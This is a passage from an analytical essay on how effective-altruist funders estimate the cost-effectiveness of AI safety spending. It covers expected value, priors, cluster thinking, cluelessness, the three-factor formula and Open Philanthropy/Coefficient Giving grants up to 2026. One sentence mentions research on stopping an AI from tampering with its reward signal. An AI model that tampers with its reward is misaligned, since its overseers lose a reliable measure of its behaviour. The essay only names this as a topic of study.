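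The blogger again answers that if there is a 1 per cent chance that people will create as many happy lives as they can, low birth rates reduce the expected value only a hundredfold, which hardly matters beside an estimate of 10⁵² future lives. He adds that some chance of an infinite number of happy lives would make the expected value infinite. As a commenter pointed out, this claim undermines itself. It would make every action infinitely good, because no action rules out that chance.

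The largest gap in Thorstad's paper on population is probably that it sets digital minds aside. Computers could copy digital minds as fast as hardware allows, so human birth rates are a poor guide to how many there would be. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious or have good lives, but the larger estimates in this debate mostly come from assuming that they would.

### Counting only the people alive now

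You can leave out future generations entirely and still have a case for working on AI risk. About 8 billion people are alive today. Keep Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion prevents 1 per cent of AI catastrophes, and count only catastrophes that kill everyone:

lives saved = 8 billion × risk × 0.01

The result depends on the probability of extinction. The 2022 tournament supplies two estimates, and Greaves and MacAskill's own figure is a cautious third.

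| Risk of extinction from AI | Source | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Greaves and MacAskill | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 304,000 | $3,300 |
| 3% | Experts, 2022 | 2.4 million | $420 |

Malaria nets cost about $4,000 per life saved. If the risk of extinction from AI is 3 per cent, AI safety is roughly ten times as cost-effective as nets. At the superforecasters' figure the two are about equal, and at 0.1 per cent nets are about three times as cost-effective. Others have reached similar conclusions. Lifland argued in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that AI safety is probably a strong priority only if we give some weight to future people. Rethink Priorities suggested that, counting only the next few generations, work on existential risk may be about as cost-effective as work on global health or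 farmed animals.

The table probably overstates the case for AI safety. The tournament's forecasts run to 2100, by which time most people alive today will have died of other causes, so the calculation works best for people who expect advanced AI soon. Nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. The guess about what $1 billion buys dates from 2021, when Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on the problem and spent less than $30 million a year on it. Extra money usually achieves less in a field that already has plenty. If $1 billion prevented 0.1 per cent of catastrophes instead of 1 per cent, even the 3 per cent estimate would only make AI safety as cost-effective as nets.

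Governments face a much lower bar than effective altruists, because they don't usually compare a policy with the best charity in the world. US agencies count a benefit of roughly $10 million or more for each death that a regulation prevents. Take the most cautious row of the table and count only the 340 million people in the United States:

340 million × 0.001 × 0.01 × $10 million = $34 billion

Spending $1 billion would bring a benefit of $34 billion, without counting benefits to foreigners or future people. The spending would still break even if it prevented only 0.03 per cent of catastrophes.

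Shulman and Thornley take a similar position in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more work on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They also think democracies should not use the longtermist argument, since it would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from the people alive today.

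## Rules for acting on weak estimates

Estimates of how many lives $100 spent on AI safety would save range from 0.03 to a trillion, and they depend on quantities nobody can measure. Donors still have to decide where to give. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then ran Open Philanthropy, spent years looking for ways to use expected value without trusting the calculations too much.

### Why the winner disappoints

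If you estimate the value of several projects without bias and fund the one with the highest estimate, it will probably turn out worse than you expected. A project can rank first because it is good or because you overestimated it, and usually both reasons contribute. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

The simplest case in Smith and Winkler's "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options that are all worth zero, and you estimate each with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so you should expect to be disappointed by that amount. If the true values are 1 apart, you pick the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a faulty simulation, as Smith and Winkler explained in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

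In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains that the curse leads you to expect too much from your choice, though the choice itself may be fine. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Choosing the project with the highest estimate can be a mistake when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 15 well-evidenced projects with 15 speculative ones. Both kinds were equally good on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-evidenced projects and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring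 the speculative projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the same thing happens when effective altruists compare causes, because the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving cash to poor people.

A later simulation on the EA Forum applied the curse to lists of existential threats. An imaginary researcher estimates the probabilities of 100 threats, is often wrong by a factor of 100, and typically overestimates the top-ranked threat about 60,000-fold. But the simulation assumes that serious threats are very rare. Its formula gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 has a true probability above 1 per cent, so almost any high estimate must be a mistake. One critic also pointed out that researchers with very different backgrounds came to worry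 about AI risk because of the arguments, not by ranking a long list.

### Combining an estimate with a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky proposed combining each estimate with a *prior*, meaning what you would have expected before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the answer should stay to the prior.

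He took the idea partly from BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work out a general formula. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the result is:

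adjusted value = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = (spread of prior)² / [(spread of prior)² + (spread of error)²]

Here "spread" means the standard deviation. Suppose you expect a typical project to do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and you have estimates for two projects:

- Project A: estimate 100, error 100. The weight w is about 0.0001, and the adjusted value is 1.01.
- Project B: estimate 10, error 1. The weight is 0.5, and the adjusted value is 5.5.

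Project A looked ten times as good as project B before the adjustment, but afterwards B looks more than five times as good as A. In titotal's simulation, the same adjustment multiplies well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. This raises the share of cases in which the evaluator chooses correctly between the two kinds from about 30 to 75 per cent.

That works well because titotal's evaluator knows how much projects vary. A real evaluator has to guess, and the guess can change the result a great deal. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5 per cent. A typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if most charities' costs per life saved lie within a factor of 10 of each other, and for $4,500 if they span a factor of 10,000.

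The shape of the prior matters even more. Karnofsky noted that you can apply the formula to logarithms, which suits quantities that vary by many factors of ten. Suppose someone estimates that an AI safety project is a trillion times (12 factors of ten) as good as a typical charity, with an error of three factors of ten either way. If charities typically differ by one factor of ten, w is 0.1 and the adjusted estimate is 1.2 factors of ten, or about 16 times as good as a typical charity. If they differ by two, the project comes out about 4,900 times as good. With the ordinary formula and an error as large as the estimate, the project would be hardly better than average.

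GiveWell does something similar in practice. Most of the evidence that deworming pills raise children's later incomes comes from a single experiment, so GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. It can defend a figure like that because it has a trial result to start from. AI safety has no such trial, so a multiplier of 0.1 is as hard to justify as one of 0.0000001.

Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting, but said maximising expected value is still right if you calculate it correctly. Amodei thought that was true in the abstract, but that in practice explicit calculations usually mislead because they are too hard to do well. Both can be right, because we know which way to correct a shaky estimate but often not how far.

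Better evidence can be worth paying for. In one simulation on the EA Forum, cutting the evaluator's typical error from 200 lives to 50 raised the lives actually saved by the top choice from 85 to 181 per million dollars. A funder with $100 million could spend up to $53 million on better estimates and still save as many lives as it would have with the worse ones.

### One long argument or many short ones

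Several independent estimates justify moving much further from the prior than one does. With the same prior as before, a single estimate of 10 with an error of 3 shrinks to 1.9. If nine independent estimates with that same error average 10, the error of the average is only 1, and the adjusted value is 5.5.

Karnofsky built a broader rule on this in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In *sequence thinking*, you put your best guess for every question into one model and accept the result. In *cluster thinking*, you consider the decision from several angles, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limit how much weight any uncertain angle gets.

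His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A careful sequence thinker marks down both estimates. The vaccine estimate falls by half for optimistic evidence and by half again for doubts about the organisation. The space estimate falls by 95 per cent for uncertainty, then by 75, 80 and 95 per cent for other reasons:

- Vaccines: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
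- Space: 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000125

If the space charity's estimate started 200 billion times higher, it still wins by a factor of 100 million, even after being cut by 2,000 times as much as the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point for the space charity and weighs it against expert opinion, the better organisation and the better track record, which all favour vaccines. In this method, a shaky argument that something is 100,000 times better counts no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times better.

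Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking because a long chain of reasoning fails if one step is badly wrong or missing. He also thought good forecasters work this way, combining several models and distrusting any that disagrees wildly with the rest. He still valued sequence thinking for finding new ideas and laying out assumptions so that others can criticise them.

Cluster thinking protects against one absurd number, but it is hard to check. Two honest people can choose different angles or limits, and neither can show the other where the mistake is. Several arguments may also share one source. Anyone who took the earlier estimates in the 2022 tournament's briefing as seven separate reasons for worry was probably counting some of the same reasoning more than once.

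The rule also counts against strange conclusions, some of which are true. In 2014 the idea that AI might soon threaten humanity sounded very strange. Two years later, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) listed the risks of advanced AI first.

### Splitting the money between worldviews

Some disagreements are about values, and better forecasts won't settle them. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, compares malaria nets with campaigns to get hens out of cages. Nets buy a year of human life for about $100, and he estimated that the campaigns bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. On these figures, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but no good if hens don't matter at all.

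Karnofsky's answer was to put substantial money behind each worldview he found plausible, a *worldview* being a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Part of his case is arithmetic. He guessed that in a field like AI risk or animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one of them is five times as good as each of the others:

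- All the money on the best one: 5 × 2 = 10
- A tenth of the money on each: 5 + 9 = 14

Splitting wins when the worldviews are equally good. But if the best is k times as good as each of the other nine, concentrating on it yields 2k and splitting yields k + 9, so splitting loses when k is more than 9. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only when the options are reasonably close in value, and said he thought they were. Someone who believes that AI safety is a billion times better than malaria nets has no reason to split on these grounds.

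His other argument doesn't need a common scale. If people with different values bargained before any of them knew who would be rich, they might well agree that whoever got the money should give some to the others' causes. On the same assumption about returns, a tenth of the money does half as much good as all of it. If the rich person's cause keeps at least a tenth, it loses at most half the good, and every other cause gains a lot.

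Open Philanthropy later planned to divide its capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, sized partly by how plausible it found each one. These plausibility weights are also judgements, but mistakes in them do limited damage. Doubling a worldview's weight doubles its money, while raising the number of future people from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ in an expected-value sum can redirect the entire budget. Diversification is therefore the most dependable of Karnofsky's rules for a large funder. He didn't recommend it to people who give $100 a year, or even $100,000, because they give too little to run into diminishing returns.

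### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

A stranger says that unless you give him $10, he will use magic powers to harm a huge number of people. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion. He then says that he will harm a thousand trillion people, so the expected harm is 1,000 people, and maximising expected value means paying him. This problem is called *Pascal's mugging*. A theory is called *fanatical* if it lets any probability, however tiny, determine the choice when the stakes are high enough.

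One rule is to ignore probabilities below a fixed cut-off, but this gives unreasonable results. The chance of dying on one short car journey is far below one in a million, yet wearing a seat belt still makes sense because people make many journeys.

Karnofsky's formula offers another way out. If your prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's claim of X comes with an error of X, the adjusted value is:

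X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 only 0.001, so threatening more people makes the mugger less persuasive. Ord objected that a normal distribution is the wrong shape for such cases, because it makes an act 40 standard deviations better than average less likely than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Yet a few people, such as officers on duty during nuclear false alarms, may have made decisions on which millions of lives depended.

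AI risk looks quite different from the mugger's threat if its probability is several per cent, since people insure their houses against much less likely events. But a donor also has to consider how likely the money is to make the difference. If the chance of extinction from AI is 3 per cent, as the tournament experts estimated, and $1 billion prevents 1 per cent of such catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, then $1 billion has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing extinction, and $100 has about a 1 in 33 billion chance.

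The second figure is tiny, like the chance that one vote decides a national election, but in both cases many small contributions together have a fair chance of mattering. This distinguishes them from Pascal's mugging, where a million people paying the mugger would achieve no more than one person paying him.

The charge of fanaticism is much stronger against the claim that AI safety is billions of times better than anything else, because nearly all of that value comes from unlikely futures that are both vast and safe. Someone who ignores those futures can still think AI risk deserves a lot of money, based on the calculation that counts only people alive today.

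The argument does depend on the risk being several per cent, and surveys don't establish that. The Forecasting Research Institute's poll of the public, whose answers changed so much with the wording, also asked about AI alone. As titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the median chance of extinction was 2 per cent in one question format and 1 in 30 million in the other. Using the same guess about how much $1 billion reduces the risk, that sum would save an expected 1.6 million living people at the first figure and fewer than three at the second.

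titotal also thinks that people mistake high numbers for humility. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a Yellowstone supereruption in the next 50 years a 5 per cent chance so as not to sound overconfident, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects the use of all such numbers in government.

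But a low estimate needs support too. The members of the public were answering a questionnaire, while the superforecasters spent months on the subject and still said 0.38 per cent. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million for Carlsmith's argument would put AI risk close to the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, but it rests mainly on the 0.1 per cent he gives the alignment premise. The comparison with Pascal's mugging fails for anyone less confident that this premise is false.

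### Not knowing whether you are helping

All these rules assume that you at least know which projects do more good than harm. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks whether we ever know that. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay will change which child they conceive. Everything that child and their descendants do then follows partly from your good deed.

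These effects don't fade over time, because they reach more and more people. They don't cancel out either. If a million effects are the same size and each is equally likely to be good or bad, their total will typically be about 800 times the size of any one of them. So nobody can know whether helping the old lady will make the world better in the end.

Greaves argues that you can ignore the chance that helping someone will change which child is later conceived. You have no more reason to think that helping will lead to the better child than to the worse one, so the two possibilities get equal probability and cancel out in the expected value. The problem arises when you have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them, which she calls *complex cluelessness*.

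In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method makes models better at doing what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which brought far more money into AI. Some people in the field think the method did harm by speeding up AI development, while others reply that companies would have found it soon anyway.

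Safety research that also speeds up AI can raise risk overall. Suppose a project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but brings advanced AI closer, and each lost year of preparation raises the risk by an unknown amount. The table shows the net change in risk, in percentage points, if the project speeds AI up by six months or by a week.

| Risk added by each lost year | AI comes six months sooner | AI comes a week sooner |
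|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.096 |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.092 |

With the six-month speed-up, the research is good if a lost year costs less than 0.2 points and bad if it costs more.

One reply is to act on your best guess anyway. If your best guess is 0.15 points a year, the research lowers the risk slightly and you should fund it. Greaves took this "sceptical response" seriously but suspected that it misses something. Lewis (2023) defends a version of it in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, where being clueless means having a probability that new evidence could easily change. On that view, you should still act on your current probability but be keen to find out more.

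The other reply is that a single number is more precise than the evidence justifies. *Imprecise probabilities* represent a belief by a set of probabilities, an old idea according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Your belief about the harm from a lost year might range from 0.1 to 0.4 points. Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) combines such beliefs with the *maximality rule*, under which you may choose any option unless some other option is better on every probability in the set. The rule then permits both funding the six-month research and refusing to. Mogensen concludes that many of effective altruism's rankings of causes are in tension with this reasonable-looking rule. *Should you go with your best guess*, a 2025 essay on the EA Forum, suggests that most projects may be neither good, bad nor neutral in expectation for the far future.

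Imprecise probabilities have their own problem, because they can permit you to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose your probability that a coin lands heads is anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and then a second bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in your range and a negative one at others, so the maximality rule lets you refuse each bet when it is offered. But if you had taken both, you would have gained $5 whichever way the coin landed.

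The rule does give an answer for the research that brings AI only a week closer, because that research lowers the risk on every row of the table. A funder who can't settle how much risk a lost year adds can still look for projects whose side effects are small even on the most pessimistic assumption. This works only if the funder has thought of the important side effects, and in 2017 few people would have listed a popular chatbot among them.

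## Ranking causes and choosing grants

A funder that splits its money between worldviews still has to choose causes within each one, and then grants within each cause. Effective altruists usually compare causes by importance (how much good solving the problem would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort would make) and neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it).

### The three-factor formula

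Open Philanthropy created the framework, and the careers service 80,000 Hours gave it units. Its guide, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", but the definitions are the same:

- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
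- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When you multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

Suppose people lose 100 million years of healthy life to a disease every year, and the world spends $10 million a year fighting it. If doubling that spending would solve 1 per cent of the problem, the extra $10 million would save a million years of healthy life, at $10 for each year saved.

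80,000 Hours turns each factor into a score, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so you add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. This disease scores 12 for importance, 4 for tractability and 8 for neglectedness, or 24 in total. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems are at least four points apart, which is a hundredfold difference. It calls a gap of three points or fewer a close call, although three points is about a 30-fold difference.

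The result also depends on how broadly you define the problem. Malaria scores better than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. To score extinction and disease on one scale, 80,000 Hours also has to decide how to weigh them against each other. In its table, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts as much as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Anyone who thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than this implies would add four points to every cause that prevents it.

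In 2016, 80,000 Hours' scores ranked AI risk first among causes and more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the gaps between causes are as large as its scores suggest, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

The EA Forum essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the movement prizes neglectedness with very little justification. The formula partly supports this criticism. A neglected problem is a better buy only because early money usually does more than later money, and a problem can be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it. Most people never reach this argument because they treat the factors as a checklist. Thing of Things' *Effective Altruism* describes the framework as an equation that very few people try to solve.

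### How Open Philanthropy chose AI

When Open Philanthropy first looked at AI risk, hardly anybody was working on it. Its short 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which planned to distribute it to researchers.

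This worried the staff, who by then thought the cause important but weren't sure that it still needed their help. The worry fits the formula, because money usually achieves less as a field gets more funding, and Musk's money, for a three-year programme, added about $3.3 million a year to a field that had been spending perhaps $2 million. But the programme had more good applicants than it could pay for, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) says that the staff spent too long on this grant, which set back their search for someone to lead work on biosecurity.

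A few months later, Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI "stands out unusually strongly" on the three criteria. The plan set targets of at least $10 million in grants each for biosecurity, criminal justice and farm animal welfare. It set no target for AI, but gave it a full-time officer and a lot of time from two senior staff, when Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff time than of money.

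In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) argued for the importance of AI as a cause by giving transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would agree, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1 per cent or more. He said that AI would probably have been a focus area even without this view, but a lower priority.

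The best survey he could find asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10 per cent chance of AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2024. He gave it little weight because he thought the researchers had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Most of these conversations were undocumented, so readers could not check how he got from them to 10 per cent.

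The other half of the importance estimate, the chance that transformative AI would go catastrophically wrong, was never quantified. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post on the case for funding, gives his impression that a global catastrophe caused by an AI accident is not very likely overall, but likely enough to matter given the stakes.

His biggest reservation had been tractability, since work on a technology decades away could easily be futile. He changed his mind after learning of technical problems that researchers could already study, such as how to stop an AI from tampering with its reward signal. He also thought that philanthropists are good at patiently building a new field. His team asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it didn't know well and got 25. The team met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few well-known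 researchers who were probably sceptics had declined to talk.

Karnofsky's reservations included the real danger of an "echo chamber". By then, Open Philanthropy had roughly estimated the good done per dollar for some grants, but its examples came from criminal justice, farm animals and development policy, not AI. For AI, its new priority, it used the formula to organise the argument, putting a number on one probability and describing the other terms in words.

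### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a small non-profit, $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined its board and, with one other member, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and little from the money itself. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on safety.

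The page explaining the grant has no estimate of the good it would do, and says that explaining the full reasoning for its size would be "prohibitively difficult". If $1 billion of safety spending prevents 1 per cent of AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed, then at that rate $30 million prevents roughly 0.03 per cent. The board seat was therefore as good as ordinary safety spending if it had about a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, which is not much to expect of a seat on the board of a leading AI developer.

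But by the same calculation, if the grant had more than a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by helping OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety and so move faster, its expected harm was greater than the good the same money would have done elsewhere. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that OpenAI was getting a public endorsement rather than a meaningful amount of cash. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

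Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership by whether it had changed anything OpenAI did. In a later EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant said it is hard to show what difference any single board member has made. This is probably true, so nobody can use the largest early grant to find out whether grants of this kind work.

### The money since then

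Another funder, the FTX Future Fund, gave away money quickly in 2022 and shut down when the FTX exchange collapsed that November. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to the movement, traces $17.9 million from the fund to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and asks several outside "recommenders" to judge applications. One of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he put in far more hours than the fund required but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb.

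Both are small beside Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The table gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The last column assumes logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1 / spending. 80,000 Hours considers this the most likely pattern.

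| Year | Committed | Value of the next dollar (2024 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | 100 |
| 2025 | $351 million | 48 |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | 17 |

Spending has grown sixfold in two years, so the next dollar does about a sixth as much good as it did in 2024, unless something else has changed. The effect depends on the whole field's spending, so the fall is smaller if other funders' spending has grown more slowly. If the others had spent a steady $200 million a year, the field's spending would have grown 3.3 times, and the next dollar would do 31% as much good as in 2024 instead of 17%.

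The effect is larger over a longer period. If the field was spending $10 million a year when 80,000 Hours put AI more than a thousand times ahead of health in developing countries, spending of $1 billion a year lowers AI's neglectedness score by four points. That shrinks a thousandfold lead to tenfold, which is a close call by the organisation's own rule.

### How shorter timelines change the sum

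Importance depends partly on the chance that transformative AI arrives while today's work is still useful. If a funder put that chance at 10 per cent in 2024 and puts it at 60 per cent now, importance has risen sixfold, other things being equal. The next dollar is then worth as much as before only if tractability and neglectedness, multiplied together, have fallen to a sixth of their earlier value.

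This adjustment is limited because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. Someone who already believed in 2024 that the chance was 50 per cent can at most double it, and even then the next dollar is worth only a third of its old value. So shorter timelines best justify the extra spending for people who used to be sceptical. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, is one of them. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he says he used to doubt that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that people with short timelines have predicted recent progress much better than he did.

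Not everyone's forecasts have shifted this much. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI before 2039. A funder that raised its estimate from 10 per cent to match the panel's would have reason to double its spending, but not to multiply it by six.

Tractability may have risen as well. Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that better AI models had made safety experiments easier, and that the field was now limited more by money and people than by good ideas. Its technical safety team more than tripled its giving that year, from $46 million to $157 million.

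Timelines also affect how fast to spend, whether or not they change how important the cause is. A funder with $5 billion for AI safety who expects transformative AI in 30 years can spend about $167 million a year. If it expects AI in five years, it can spend $1 billion a year, because any money left over will come too late to help. The last dollar spent each year then does less good than it would under the slower plan, but saving it would do even less.

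Or the 2024 budget may have been too small. Coefficient Giving tries to make the last dollar in every cause do about the same amount of good. If its AI grants in 2024 were six times as good as its other grants, it could increase them sixfold without changing its views. Berger says the technical safety team had a slow start, but the public figures don't show whether AI grants were that much better.

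### How Coefficient decides on a grant now

The general approach is still *hits-based giving*, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve an enormous amount. Coefficient's favourite example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It got its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some people at Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. One success picked in hindsight doesn't show whether hits-based giving works, because a funder also needs to know how many similar grants failed.

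The procedure has become much quicker. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from just one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation about his plan for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. A separate team, started in 2025 by Claire Zabel, plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of timelines.

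Grants have also become larger. Most of Coefficient's grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It hopes to use AI systems to help find more rigorous ways of aligning AI, or else learn why that is so hard. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it gets $108 million outright and the other $52 million only if hiring goes well and it needs the computing power. The whole grant process took six weeks.

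Splitting the grant like this limits the cost of a mistake. If hiring fails, Coefficient finds out before it has committed the last third. Speed also has benefits, especially for anyone who thinks there may be only a few years left. But staff who decide in 12 days must rely almost entirely on what they already believe about the person and the problem.

Coefficient also looks for founders. Its Project Tailwind offers up to $2 million to develop an idea for an AI safety organisation and up to $20 million to build one, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports.

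None of these announcements estimates how much a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe. Coefficient's staff do use cost-effectiveness calculations, and have started using AI to help with them, but the public case for the $160 million is about the quality of the team and the urgency of the problem. GiveWell is far more explicit. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says that, as its budget grew, GiveWell lowered the minimum cost-effectiveness for a programme from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which may allow about $90 million in extra grants this year.

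GiveWell can do this because researchers have tested bed nets and vaccines in trials. AI safety lacks similar evidence, which is a good reason not to publish a precise figure. But a rough range, with the guesses labelled, would still let outsiders see how much lower the bar is at $1 billion than it was at $168 million.

### Does global health still get more?

Zachary Robinson said global health gets much more money than AI, but he was defending effective altruism against the charge that it is only about AI, so the claim is worth checking.

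| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's grants, all for global health and development | $418 million | about $1 billion |
| Coefficient's grants for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | over $1 billion |

Global health was ahead in 2025, and by more than the table shows, because Coefficient also makes health grants that don't go through GiveWell. A Coefficient Giving newsletter describes one of these, a $165 million fund that helps poorer countries adapt to cuts in foreign aid. In 2026 the two rows are about equal. Both rows leave out other funders, and no complete breakdown by cause seems to exist. Robinson is right about the past, but "much more" is doubtful for 2026.

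The growth in AI funding hasn't come from cutting health funding. Coefficient has promised $1 billion for GiveWell's grants in the near term, and GiveWell expects to more than double its spending this year.

### The expected wave of donations

Coefficient's second reason for growing quickly is that it expects a lot of new money and wants to build organisations that can use it. Much of that money would come from the staff of AI companies. Anthropic's stock market debut in autumn 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the debut price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund.

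Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put it at about $40 billion, if two companies list on the stock market. These intentions may not all become grants. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, prices may fall before then, and a historian of philanthropy told WFTV that few technology executives have managed to give away nearly all their wealth.

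Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, but a small share would be enough to transform the field. If 5 per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion did, the field would get $1.85 billion a year on top of Coefficient's $1 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would then do about a third as much good as it does now. So Coefficient is right that a dollar does more good this year than in two years, especially if it trains people who can later spend the rest well.

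The money could also arrive faster than good uses for it. In *The Flood*, Leicht sees this problem among AI safety advocates in Washington, where a handful of groups use similar tactics. New donors would have to overfund those groups or stay out, and he wants people to build a wider range of organisations first.

### One dominant funder

Rough estimates from public figures suggest that Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money given by the main AI safety funders in 2025. It can also be a new organisation's only funder, as it is initially for Resolution. If Coefficient's staff overlook something, the field will probably overlook it too, because people who disagree with them find it harder to get funding.

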